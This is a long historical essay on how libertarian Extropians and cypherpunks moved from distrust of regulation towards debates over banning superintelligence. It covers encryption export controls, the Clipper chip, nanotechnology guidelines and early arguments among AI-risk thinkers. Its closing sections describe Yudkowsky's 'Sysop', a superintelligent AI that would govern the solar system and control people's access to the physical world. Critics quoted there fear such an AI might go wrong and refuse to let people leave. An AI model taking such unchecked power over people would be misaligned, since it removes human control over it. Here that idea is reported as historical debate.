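# From Libertarian Distrust of Regulation to Calls for AI Pauses and Treaties

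## The Extropians and their case against the state, 1988–2003

The Extropians were a small, mostly American movement of the late 1980s and 1990s. They wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence, and they expected free markets rather than governments to achieve this. They were one branch of transhumanism, the wider view that people should use science to move beyond the present human condition. They matter to the politics of artificial intelligence because several people who later warned about AI spent part of the 1990s arguing on their mailing list. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now wants governments to forbid building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) and to enforce the ban by treaty. Many people who never belonged to the movement want the same.

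### The magazine, the institute and the list

Max More (formerly O'Connor), a philosopher from Bristol, moved to Los Angeles after finishing at Oxford in 1988. That year he and Tom W. Bell, a fellow graduate student who used the pen name T.O. Morrow, founded the magazine *Extropy*, named after their word for the opposite of entropy. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes 2002), a history by a transhumanist critical of the group's politics, reports that the first issue already listed libertarian politics among the magazine's topics. Hughes dates the Extropy Institute to 1992, while the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990. The group's mailing list began in August 1991.

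The Extropians remained a small group. When McClellan (1995) profiled them for the *Observer* in *The Tomorrow People*, they had about 360 paying members and another 500 people on their mailing list, and the institute was an upstairs room in More's apartment. More told McClellan that private owners would look after the oceans and the air better than anyone does now. In *Call To Libertarians*, Moulton (2011) recalled hearing of the Extropian list through a libertarian mailing list. By Moulton's recollection, virtually everyone on the Extropian list in its first couple of years was a libertarian or knew the philosophy well, though at least one was a socialist. Some members were also cypherpunks, activists for strong encryption.

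Four people on the list reappear in the later debate about AI. McClellan called Robin Hanson, now an economist, "chief among the thinkers" in the magazine. Anders Sandberg founded a Swedish transhumanist group called Aleph. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, commented on drafts of the movement's principles and organised a rival body, the World Transhumanist Association, which Hughes dates to 1997. In 2000 Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager when he joined, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

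The four did not all share More's politics. Hughes describes Bostrom and Sandberg as politically open-minded, and the founding declaration they helped to write for the new association endorsed no party or platform. It also warned that intelligent life could go extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. If Bostrom later favoured strong global institutions, that is weak evidence that he changed his politics.

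### The argument against central control

The fullest statement of the Extropian case is More's *Order Without Orderers* (1991), which draws heavily on the economist Friedrich Hayek. More distinguishes constructed orders, which people design, such as cars and computer programs, from spontaneous orders, such as languages, species and markets, which arise without a designer when many separate elements follow the same rules. He thought spontaneous order was better for whole societies, but not for everything, since a paper, for example, needs a writer to organise it. He argued that a designed order can be only as complex as its designers can understand, and that a society is more complex than that.

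The next step in the argument is that a planner who wants to run an economy needs to know what billions of people want and can do. Some will refuse to say, and others cannot, because much of what makes a producer successful is tacit knowledge, skill that can't be put into words. The statistics a government does receive contain large errors, and by the time officials have corrected them the economy has changed. More added that planners could not coordinate all this information however powerful their computers were. With prices, nobody has to know everything, because what a producer charges reflects her private know-how and her customers don't need it explained.

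More then applied the same reasoning to human enhancement. H.G. Wells had hoped that scientific experts would plan the world, but More thought governments were as unable to plan the transformation of the species as they were to plan an industry. He expected people who tried different paths to find things nobody had thought to look for, and a free market to give them reasons to share what they found. He therefore called for repealing the laws that restrict experiments with transformative technology, beginning with the abolition of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose restrictions he blamed for many thousands of early deaths a year. The only limit on experimenters would be a duty not to interfere with anyone else's path. He argued that property rights, consistently applied, would make polluters pay for the damage they did.

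In the essay, Max More used AI as another example to support his argument. He expected intelligent machines to resemble brains, with no central processor, and thought their parts might bid against one another for resources, as firms do. He did not discuss what such a machine might do to people.

The argument from knowledge is strongest against officials who want to direct an economy in detail. A government that bans a single activity needs to know only whether anyone is doing it, not what everyone wants. An Extropian would answer that the government must also know which activities to ban, and that the FDA shows how harmful mistakes about this can be. The argument from trial and error depends on errors staying small enough for others to survive and learn from them. More's essay contains no example of an experiment that could kill people who never agreed to it, on a scale nobody could compensate,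 which is the kind of experiment at issue in the later dispute.

### Law without a state

Max More left open whether a free market needs a state to protect property, and in 1991 he had little to say about what power does to those who hold it. His co-founder, Tom Bell, addressed both subjects in *Privately Produced Law* (1991), arguing that English rulers extended their law because they profited from it. In Bell's account, Anglo-Saxon neighbours stood surety for one another in groups of ten or twelve, and an offender paid the victim. Kings began to back weak plaintiffs in return for a surcharge, which made law enforcement profitable, and King Alfred then claimed the surcharge for any assault in the kingdom. Henry II's travelling judges also collected taxes. Eventually the law treated murder and theft as offences against the state, and the fines went to the king.

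Bell's alternative was a market in which courts compete for customers and insurers do most of the enforcing. Suppose someone breaks a contract with you and refuses to go to court. Your insurer pays your claim, takes over your right to restitution, and arranges a hearing with the other party's insurer. If the other party loses, his insurer raises his premiums or ends his policy, and other insurers learn of it through a shared credit bureau. Someone with no insurance would find few people willing to trade with him. If he harmed someone anyway, the victim's insurer could pursue him itself or sell the claim to a private police agency, which could seize his assets or garnish his wages.

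Bell thought the agencies would not fight each other, because war is expensive and a firm that cannot tax has to charge its customers for it. He cited a serious objection from William Landes and Richard Posner, who argued that private judges depend on state courts to back up their decisions, create too few precedents and leave a muddle of conflicting jurisdictions. Bell thought the economist Bruce Benson had answered them, partly with the example of medieval merchants' law. But Bell conceded that nobody could guarantee the system would work, and he declined to call himself an anarcho-capitalist.

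The circle disagreed even on this favourite topic, both about how much government would be left and about how libertarian the result would be. Hanson's *Law as a Regulated Private Good* proposed a compromise in which private bodies would choose, judge and enforce the law while a central "government" policed them under antitrust rules. Hanson feared that these bodies might otherwise collude on a large scale, leading to war and tyranny. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) pointed out to the list that a market in law need not produce laissez-faire, because where a large majority despises some freedom, the right to enjoy it might cost more than anyone could pay.

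### What happened to "Spontaneous Order"

The movement's creed was a short document that More kept revising. In 1996 Finney reread posts from August 1991 and found that the principle about society was then called "Cooperative Diversity". "Spontaneous Order" soon replaced it. Version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (January 1996) declared that society was "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards power shared among autonomous agents and coordinated by the market. It rejected coercion even for the good of the whole and accused environmentalists of "irresponsible doomsday predictions". It favoured careful development of powerful technologies but did not specify who would enforce this.

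That summer, list members argued about the principle for weeks. In an exchange preserved by Rongey (1996), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that the state had also emerged without a designer, and that free markets tend to drift into monopoly. Rongey replied that he would resist having any social structure imposed on him, however well studied it was. Finney raised a similar point about governments. More answered on August 11 that a spontaneous process can produce things hostile to spontaneous order, and that governments might be among them. Eight days later, he announced that "Self-Ownership" would replace the principle.

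More's stated reasons for this apparent retreat were about communication. He said that people without the theoretical background found the idea of spontaneous order confusing, and that it might suggest Extropians liked every such order. His view of markets had not changed, and in the same debate he maintained that they select better results than "any other known system".

The substantive change came in the autumn of 1998. On September 4, More posted a first draft of version 3.0, saying that he wanted a more sober style. On September 12 he still insisted that the document should explicitly favour markets. By October 11, after more criticism from members, he had dropped both "Spontaneous Order" and "any talk of markets as fundamental". He still thought markets were usually the best way to organise things, but he no longer wanted to make that belief a condition of membership, and he mentioned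 one subscriber's scheme for a moneyless economy as something the creed should allow. Ten days later he told the list that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order". (Hughes puts this revision in 2000, but More's posts date from 1998.) More had also come to find the name "Self-Ownership" too political, and changed it to "Self-Direction".

Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (1998) endorses the rule of law and describes law and government as means to happiness and progress. It drops the earlier line about leaving democracy behind and the attack on doomsday predictions. It also narrows version 2.6's rejection of central control by self-proclaimed experts to *coercive* central control. It argues explicitly that coercive power corrupts those who hold it, so the rules must bind legislators and enforcers too, an argument More had barely touched in 1991. The Christian Transhumanist Association's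 page *Principles of Extropy*, which lists the versions, gives the heading of the principle in the later version 3.1 as "Open Society - information and democracy".

One subscriber, Dick Gray, wrote in December 1998 of his "surprise and chagrin" that More had disowned the definition of Extropians as libertarian transhumanists. More's reply went further than the new text. He wrote that he would feel silly telling people they could not be Extropians because they thought government action was, for now, the only feasible way to deal with a genuine problem affecting practically everyone. He had no particular problem in mind, but the later case for AI treaties takes this form. More, the movement's founder, had thus accepted this kind of argument before most of its members thought of AI as a danger. In 2002, however, he still held that the principles excluded "highly statist views".

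The members' politics changed less than the Extropian Principles did. In 2000 Corwyn Alambar, in *Some thoughts on Politics*, asked whether everyone on the list was a libertarian or the list only gave that impression, and doubted that there was room for someone who was not. A few weeks later Elaine Walker, in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, regretted the loss of the old principles and called the new ones "politically correct", though her complaint was more about lost vigour than about the state. Hughes reports that in a poll of the list in early 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15% chose alternatives that mostly favoured a minimal state.

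The Extropians softened their anti-statism before AI risk became a political cause, but mainly by no longer officially requiring it. Fear of technology seems to have had little to do with the change. In his posts, More gave his reasons as clarity, broader appeal and openness to other economic systems. Hughes, who was hostile to the Extropians, found that list members generally dismissed talk of technological catastrophe, saying the problems could be fixed or the risk was worth taking. According to a poll posted to the list, even the word "Extropian" was out of favour by 2004. The institute closed in 2006.

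### From the list to AI risk

Some people in Extropian circles went on to other communities. The rationalists, who try to reason with fewer errors, gathered around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Many of them came to believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to do the most good with their money and careers. Their movement took shape around 2010, partly in Oxford, where Bostrom and Sandberg worked, and became a large source of staff and funding for AI safety.

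Both groups worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or humanity want. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the model does well on huge amounts of data and practice tasks. The processing power for this is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest runs take well over 10^25 of them. Few companies can make the chips, so a government could hope to count and control compute.

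The old circle's first answers avoided government. Yudkowsky imagined a "Sysop", a benevolent AI that would keep order instead of a state, and More wrote a "Proactionary Principle" to defend the freedom to innovate. Yet in 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with states tracking the chips and prepared to use force against violators. How did someone from a circle that had wanted to abolish the FDA come to support such controls, and how many of the others agreed with him?

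## Cypherpunks and the fight over encryption exports, 1991–2000

While the Extropians debated whether society needed a state, some of them were also in a dispute with the US government over encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The government wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption, but it largely gave up over the 1990s. The cypherpunks, who wrote encryption software and gave it away, had predicted this from the start. Their experience was the best evidence people in these circles had that governments can't control a technology.

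### Encryption as a weapon

The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) recounts that until the 1970s the most advanced encryption belonged mainly to soldiers, diplomats and spies. Twenty years later, US law still classed encryption as a munition. Americans could make, sell and use any encryption at home, but they generally needed a State Department licence to export it. Even offering a free program for download required a licence, because foreigners could download it.

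Weak encryption was easier to export. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software with little trouble if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and 40 bits allow about 1.1 trillion. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. A student at MIT did the same the following January with one $83,000 machine. At that machine's speed, trying every 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own civilian standard, would have taken about 2,700 years.

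The limit also weakened security inside the United States. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and many did not want to maintain a separate version with stronger encryption for Americans. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser, one with strong encryption that it sold in shops and one with weak encryption that anyone could download. Most Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get.

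### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should let the government read their customers' messages. That June the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread around the world. He explained in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later lawsuit, that he wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal.

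The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of breaking the arms export rules. In November 1994, customs officers detained him at Dulles airport and questioned him without a lawyer. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. In *News Release* (1996), his lawyer, Philip Dubois, suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government feared a court would strike the law down. But Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal, and the prosecutor said the same, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann wrote that the investigation had made PGP more popular. He added that he had wanted it to spread worldwide but could not say so at the time because that would have helped prove intent.

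The rules were also hard to apply consistently. The engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about a textbook that contained encryption programs, and officials let him export it. They classified a floppy disk with essentially the same programs as a defence article. MIT Press then published all of PGP as a $55 book, in type that a scanner could read, and asked the State Department whether the book needed a licence. The department had still not answered when Zimmermann made his declaration.

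### The Clipper chip

Export rules did not restrict encryption sold within the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a substitute, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip as a voluntary compromise between privacy and law enforcement. The administration said it was not banning other encryption, but it declined to say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption.

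Matt Blaze described how the system worked in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Each chip had a permanent key, and two agencies would each hold half of a copy. For every call, the two chips also agreed on a temporary key. A chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a 128-bit block containing the sending chip's serial number, the temporary key encrypted with that chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to detect fakes. Police with authority for a wiretap would record the call and open the block with a key common to all the chips. They would then use the serial number to get both halves of the permanent key from the agencies, combine them, and decrypt the temporary key and then the conversation.

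The government adopted the design as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although nearly all the written comments opposed it. The NSA had given Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a card containing a related chip and had agreed that he could publish what he found. He noticed that the receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted temporary key, because it did not have the sending chip's permanent key. It could test only the checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore feed made-up blocks to his own chip until it accepted one, after about that many tries, and send the fake block with his messages. The other party's chip would work normally, but police who opened the block would find nothing useful.

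The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that the chip still met its basic design objective and that nobody had to use it. The flaw Blaze discovered let users keep the NSA's strong cipher while shutting the police out. It gave eavesdroppers no new way to listen, so it doesn't prove that back doors let intruders in, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

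Blaze doubts that a better chip would have succeeded. By then, companies could add encryption to their software at almost no cost, while Clipper required them to buy special hardware. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the system.

### The case against control

The cypherpunks began meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 1992. At the first meeting Tim May, a former Intel physicist, read out his *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988). It predicted that encryption would let people do business without knowing each other's names, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate. May expected the state to resist by pointing to drug dealers, tax evaders and threats to national security, and he wrote that "many of these concerns will be valid". He even expected markets for assassination, but he didn't think any of this would stop the technology.

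In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993), Eric Hughes (not the James Hughes who wrote the history of transhumanist politics) argued that nobody can destroy software once enough people have copies or shut down a widely dispersed system, and that a law against encryption reaches only as far as the nation's border. He preferred writing code to asking for permission, and said the cypherpunks did not much care whether others approved.

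Neither manifesto said much about whom controls would burden, but Zimmermann (1993) addressed this in testimony to Congress. He conceded that encryption would help some criminals, just as cars pollute the air, and asked whether the country meant to imprison "our honest, well-intentioned software engineers". Critics of Clipper asked why a criminal would buy a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. The Research Council's committee found a case in which controls had burdened honest users. Intruders had apparently copied computer files at a multinational company's support office in China. The export rules had made it hard for the company to encrypt the files because a Chinese firm owned the site.

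Another argument was that people other than the police might use a back door. Blaze pointed out that a database of everyone's spare keys would be a very attractive target for thieves. Zimmermann was more worried about its lawful owners. In his declaration he warned that a future government could scan email for keywords and follow every move of its opponents, until it was almost impossible to vote out. By 1998 More had reached a similar view of coercive power. This argument holds even if officials are competent, and it gets stronger if they are good at surveillance.

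By March 1996 one security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, which supported the prediction that code would spread. The Research Council's committee agreed that major powers already had encryption that was unbreakable in practice, and that hundreds of thousands of people could download such software. But it concluded that export controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world, because most people used whatever came with their ordinary software, and much of that software was made by American firms that obeyed the law. The committee could not tell how large the effect was, since few people used encryption even in the United States.

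Senior intelligence officials also expected only a delay, since they knew that their ability to listen in would eventually decline. May and Hughes seem to have been right that the state could not keep strong encryption from determined people. They said less about the much larger number of people who would never look for it, and the law did make a difference to those people for some years.

### People in both circles

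Several people took part in both the cypherpunk and Extropian circles. Hal Finney, one of PGP's early programmers, also posted to the Extropian list. Nick Szabo, a cypherpunk computer scientist, published an essay in *Extropy* in 1996 on "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out. Perry Metzger, who discussed Blaze's attack on the cypherpunk list in June 1994, had helped run the Extropian list in its early years. Wei Dai, who proposed an anonymous electronic currency to the cypherpunks in 1998, also wrote to the Extropians.

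These men shared an interest in replacing institutions with software. Encryption offered a way to try some of what More and Bell had proposed without first repealing any laws. That made it easy to conclude that regulating technology was futile as well as harmful, although the encryption dispute was evidence about only one technology.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

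His lawyers argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a language in which scientists express ideas. If so, requiring an author to get a licence before publishing it is a prior restraint, which means the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts very rarely allow this, and they expect a licensing scheme to have clear standards, short deadlines and quick review by a judge. The export rules for encryption had none of these. The government answered that it was regulating what the code did when a computer ran it, regardless of the ideas the code expressed.

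Judge Marilyn Patel sided with Bernstein, first against the State Department's rules and then, in August 1997, against the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them. She suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel upheld her decision two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" over scientific expression. She compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. Her reasoning was narrower than Patel's. She objected to this licensing scheme but did not hold that all software is speech or that the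 government could never restrict it.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The government then changed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and Patel dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but Fletcher's opinion is not binding on any court.

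The idea that code is speech survived in other courts. In a similar suit by the law professor Peter Junger, the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, though it added that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, ruling against a publisher of files for making guns, set out a test for how far the Amendment protects a particular piece of code. American courts have therefore not settled that all code is protected as speech.

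### Why the controls gave way

The government loosened the rules in stages. In 1996 the Research Council's committee recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and, Tech Monitor reported, opposed any immediate, aggressive promotion of spare-key systems. That November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way of recovering keys by the end of 1998. The government dropped that condition in 1999. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a review, and exempted publicly available source code from licensing. Zimmermann says the restrictions "finally collapsed" that year, though reviews and bans on sales to some countries remained.

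Activists helped bring about the outcome, which Zimmermann calls a triumph of activism, but they had powerful allies. Software companies were losing foreign sales, online shops needed security, and Congress's advisers wanted looser rules. It is hard to say what the cypherpunks would have achieved if industry had wanted the controls to stay.

Losing also hurt the government less than it had feared. In the official wiretap count for 2010, ten years after the rules changed, Blaze found that police had met encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and that it had not kept them from the evidence in any of the six. He thought this was because police could usually find the message or the key on somebody's computer. The figures cover only wiretaps, and only up to 2010, but they suggest that the state could adapt after it lost. May had expected more harm to the government than this and had been willing to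 accept it.

The victory also concerned software in particular. The Research Council's committee observed that a disk with encryption software on it looks like any other disk, and that a single copy taken abroad could be the source of unlimited perfect copies. It thought the government could control encryption hardware in much the same way as ordinary weapons. The cypherpunks never had to disprove this, because anyone with a personal computer could run PGP. Today's rules on AI chips apply to scarce hardware, whereas a trained model published by its developer is much more like PGP.

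## Early answers to dangerous technology without regulation, 1999–2008

In April 2000, three months after the US government freed most encryption exports, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), which might spread as easily as software and do far more damage, threatened to make humans an endangered species.

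Self-replication worried Joy most, because a microbe or machine that copies itself can turn one mistake into a catastrophe, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected small groups to be able to misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research too dangerous to pursue. He took the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent and accepted that checking compliance would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (Dixon, 2000) described the idea as voluntary relinquishment. But a voluntary ban does not stop people who ignore it, and the comparison with weapons treaties implied that inspectors would be needed.

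Joy said his alarm began with a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who became one of his main critics. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He thought a broad ban would push the work underground, and he pointed out that defenders had so far controlled computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He was willing to give up narrower technologies, such as machines that could replicate in the wild.

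D. den Otter, a member of the Extropian list, thought that advanced technology would probably kill everyone sooner or later, but that stopping progress was neither possible nor desirable. Den Otter's best hope was to get into space. So at least some members took catastrophe seriously but didn't think anyone could forbid the technology.

### Voluntary rules for nanotechnology

The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, tried to write rules that needed no government. It drafted them after a workshop in Monterey in February 1999 and published them in June 2000, according to its announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*. The institute had close ties to the Extropians. Yudkowsky, for example, signed his posts that year as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of Foresight.

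The Foresight Institute's guidelines asked developers to control themselves before anyone imposed "reflexive, or poorly informed controls" on them. One rule said that a device carrying instructions for copying itself should encrypt them, so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. A faulty copy would then fail to reproduce, and the machines could not evolve. The institute said the need for further controls might depend on how well the voluntary ones worked.

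Its model was the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA, which it called self-regulation by biotechnologists. They are a weaker precedent for self-regulation than that description suggests, because the NIH is a government agency and a laboratory that broke its rules could lose federal money.

By 2006 the institute had become somewhat more open to a role for government. It released version 6 of the guidelines, by Jacobstein (2006), in time for a presentation to a US Senate committee meeting on nanotechnology. The new version discussed the need for practitioners, industry, nonprofits and government to enforce controls together, as the institute noted when announcing the release.

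Nobody had built a self-replicating nanomachine, so the original rules were never really tested. The closest test of voluntary methods involved ordinary nanomaterials. Between September 2006 and September 2008, the British government asked companies to report what they were making. It received twelve completed responses, and a telephone survey produced one more. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution then recommended making the reports compulsory.

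### The Proactionary Principle

Max More's alternative, *The Proactionary Principle*, was a test that any proposed restriction would have to pass. He wrote the first version after the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, whose participants included Kurzweil and Foresight's Christine Peterson. More meant his principle to replace the precautionary principle, which in its common form holds that when an activity threatens serious harm, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing it.

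More objected that the precautionary principle counted the dangers of new technology but not the harm of going without it. He also thought it treated nature as benign, since nobody applied it to viruses or floods. His near-final draft, which he posted in November 2005, began from the claim that freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He argued that anyone proposing a restriction should judge the risk by science rather than popular fear, count the benefits lost as well as the harms avoided, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

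In its full version, the Extropy Institute also advised decision makers to put immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones. It also advised them to set a date or event for reconsidering each restriction.

In 2004 superintelligence was distant and uncertain, so those criteria put it low on More's list, but the chance that its effects might be irreversible was a reason to rank it high. More's tie-breaker was to choose the measure with the best expected result, which required a probability nobody had. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes the choice between the precautionary and proactionary principles as one between resolving problems before acting and fixing them along the way. The second approach is possible only if people survive the first problem.

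By 2006 More was advising regulators to use his principle if they had to be involved, a milder position than his 1991 call to abolish the Food and Drug Administration. But he feared that global regulation would impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone. He preferred industry standards, self-regulation, published scorecards and pressure from ethical investors.

### Yudkowsky's case against regulation

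Yudkowsky was more worried than More and at least as opposed to regulating AI. His general politics are less clear. In January 2002 he replied to Hughes's history, which had described the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, as a comforting idea for libertarians because it required no collective action. Yudkowsky asked what the staff of the Singularity Institute were doing, then, "knitting sweaters?" He wrote that people working towards the Singularity were a separate group from the Extropians and included progressives such as Ben Goertzel. He called Hughes's habit of arranging everything around supporters and opponents of liberalism "appallingly parochial". He didn't say whether he was a libertarian.

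Yudkowsky clearly rejected both regulation and relinquishment in a chapter on policy in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length paper for the institute. The paper set out how to build an AI that would be benevolent and would want to stay that way, an early version of what people now call alignment.

He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make an AI Friendly. He thought a review board would help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and that the board would force its ideas on all the others. He also expected Congress to prefer rules that sounded absolute, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he thought would not work.

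Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. An inspector could easily check whether a nanomachine encrypted its blueprint, as Foresight recommended. But Yudkowsky compared a law requiring Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into well-separated parts. Someone who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. His one argument from principle was that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" fails as a justification as soon as a second person says it.

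The point about inspection is a good argument against laws that tell researchers how to make an AI safe, but it has little force against a ban on building one. Yudkowsky had a different argument against a ban. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". If some countries banned AI, he argued, computers would go on improving until first a hostile state, then a faction and finally "a lone hacker in a basement" could build it. He said that anyone who hoped to stop computers from improving should first try getting rid of nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

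He also did not think delay would help, because faster computers make AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier to understand. With enough computing power, crude methods such as artificial evolution would work as well as careful design, and a project that skipped safety would finish first. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. A failed ban would make things worse by silencing public research and leaving the field to people who cared less about safety.

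He also thought fear led people to compare risks badly. They might reject a plan with a certain 20% risk of killing everyone in favor of one with a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of a danger that is 90% likely to be fatal. The second plan has about an 86% risk of killing everyone. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the numbers, and he had no measurements to show that building Friendly AI carried only a 20% risk.

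His own policy was "selective support", which meant choosing which technology should arrive first and speeding it up. He argued that a ban accomplishes nothing until its supporters have enough political power, whereas every extra researcher or donor helps a project a little. He also allowed for people who understood the problem putting informal pressure on careless projects.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this was a basic mistake. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the institute had failed to see how much safe AI depended on politics. That May he outlined an alternative in which governments would forbid military use of learning machines above a set number of operations per second, and international bodies modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would oversee the rules. In a looser version, private projects could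 get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and proved that their designs complied. Goertzel thought the disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. If it improved gradually, regulators might have a part to play, but if one system suddenly improved itself far beyond human ability, they would be too late.

### The Sysop

If governments could not keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, another safeguard was needed. In March 2000, replying to den Otter, Yudkowsky proposed an AI called the "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) imagines people uploading their minds into computers and becoming far more intelligent. The Sysop would give everyone that opportunity and stop them from harming one another. To do so, it would have to stay more intelligent than any of them, and either keep stronger defences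 or control their access to the physical world. Yudkowsky thought there was a realistic chance of creating an AI with such instructions before 2015.

Another member suggested mutual deterrence, like that between nuclear powers, and asked to be the enforcer. Yudkowsky answered that deterrence would fail against nanotechnology and superintelligent minds, and he told the member, "I don't trust you. I can't see your source code".

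*Creating Friendly AI* gives the fuller argument. Suppose many superintelligences each run a separate community with its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor can destroy everybody who lacks a superintelligent protector. If defence is easier, a cruel ruler can torture trillions of people without anyone outside being able to intervene. Yudkowsky compared adding more communities to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had an independent 1% chance of being an aggressor, for instance, the chance of at least one aggressor would be about 63% with a hundred AIs and about 95% with three hundred. He concluded that a Friendly AI would probably become a single operating system for the solar system.

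He imagined this system as powerful but unobtrusive. Each of the six billion people then alive might receive an equal share of the solar system and do almost anything with it. Someone who tried to turn their matter into a laser aimed at another person's house would get an error message. To stop people from making so many copies of themselves that they ended up in poverty, the Sysop might require a parent to give each new citizen a minimum amount of computing power.

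Yudkowsky insisted that he was predicting this arrangement, not designing it. The AI would adopt it only if that turned out to be the best way of being Friendly. His colleague Brian Atkins said the same in December 2001 on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, writing that the institute was "not about building a Sysop". But they were trying to build a mind they expected to take this power, and they regarded that as a good outcome.

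### Objections from the lists

These arguments did not reassure everyone in a circle that prized self-ownership. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that the Sysop would tell him what he could do with his own computing material, made by his own tiny robots. He thought people had to choose between freedom with a risk of destruction and safety in a cage, and he chose freedom. He thought either would be better than the present, which he called a cage with spikes.

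Yudkowsky challenged such critics to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. In response, Jim Fehlinger asked whether its clients could all agree to abandon it. He argued that the Sysop would have to keep growing to stay ahead of them and, over an unlimited time, might go wrong. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly superintelligence would give up the role if the arrangement failed, and would then let people go. That answer works only if the AI is still Friendly at the time, which Fehlinger doubted.

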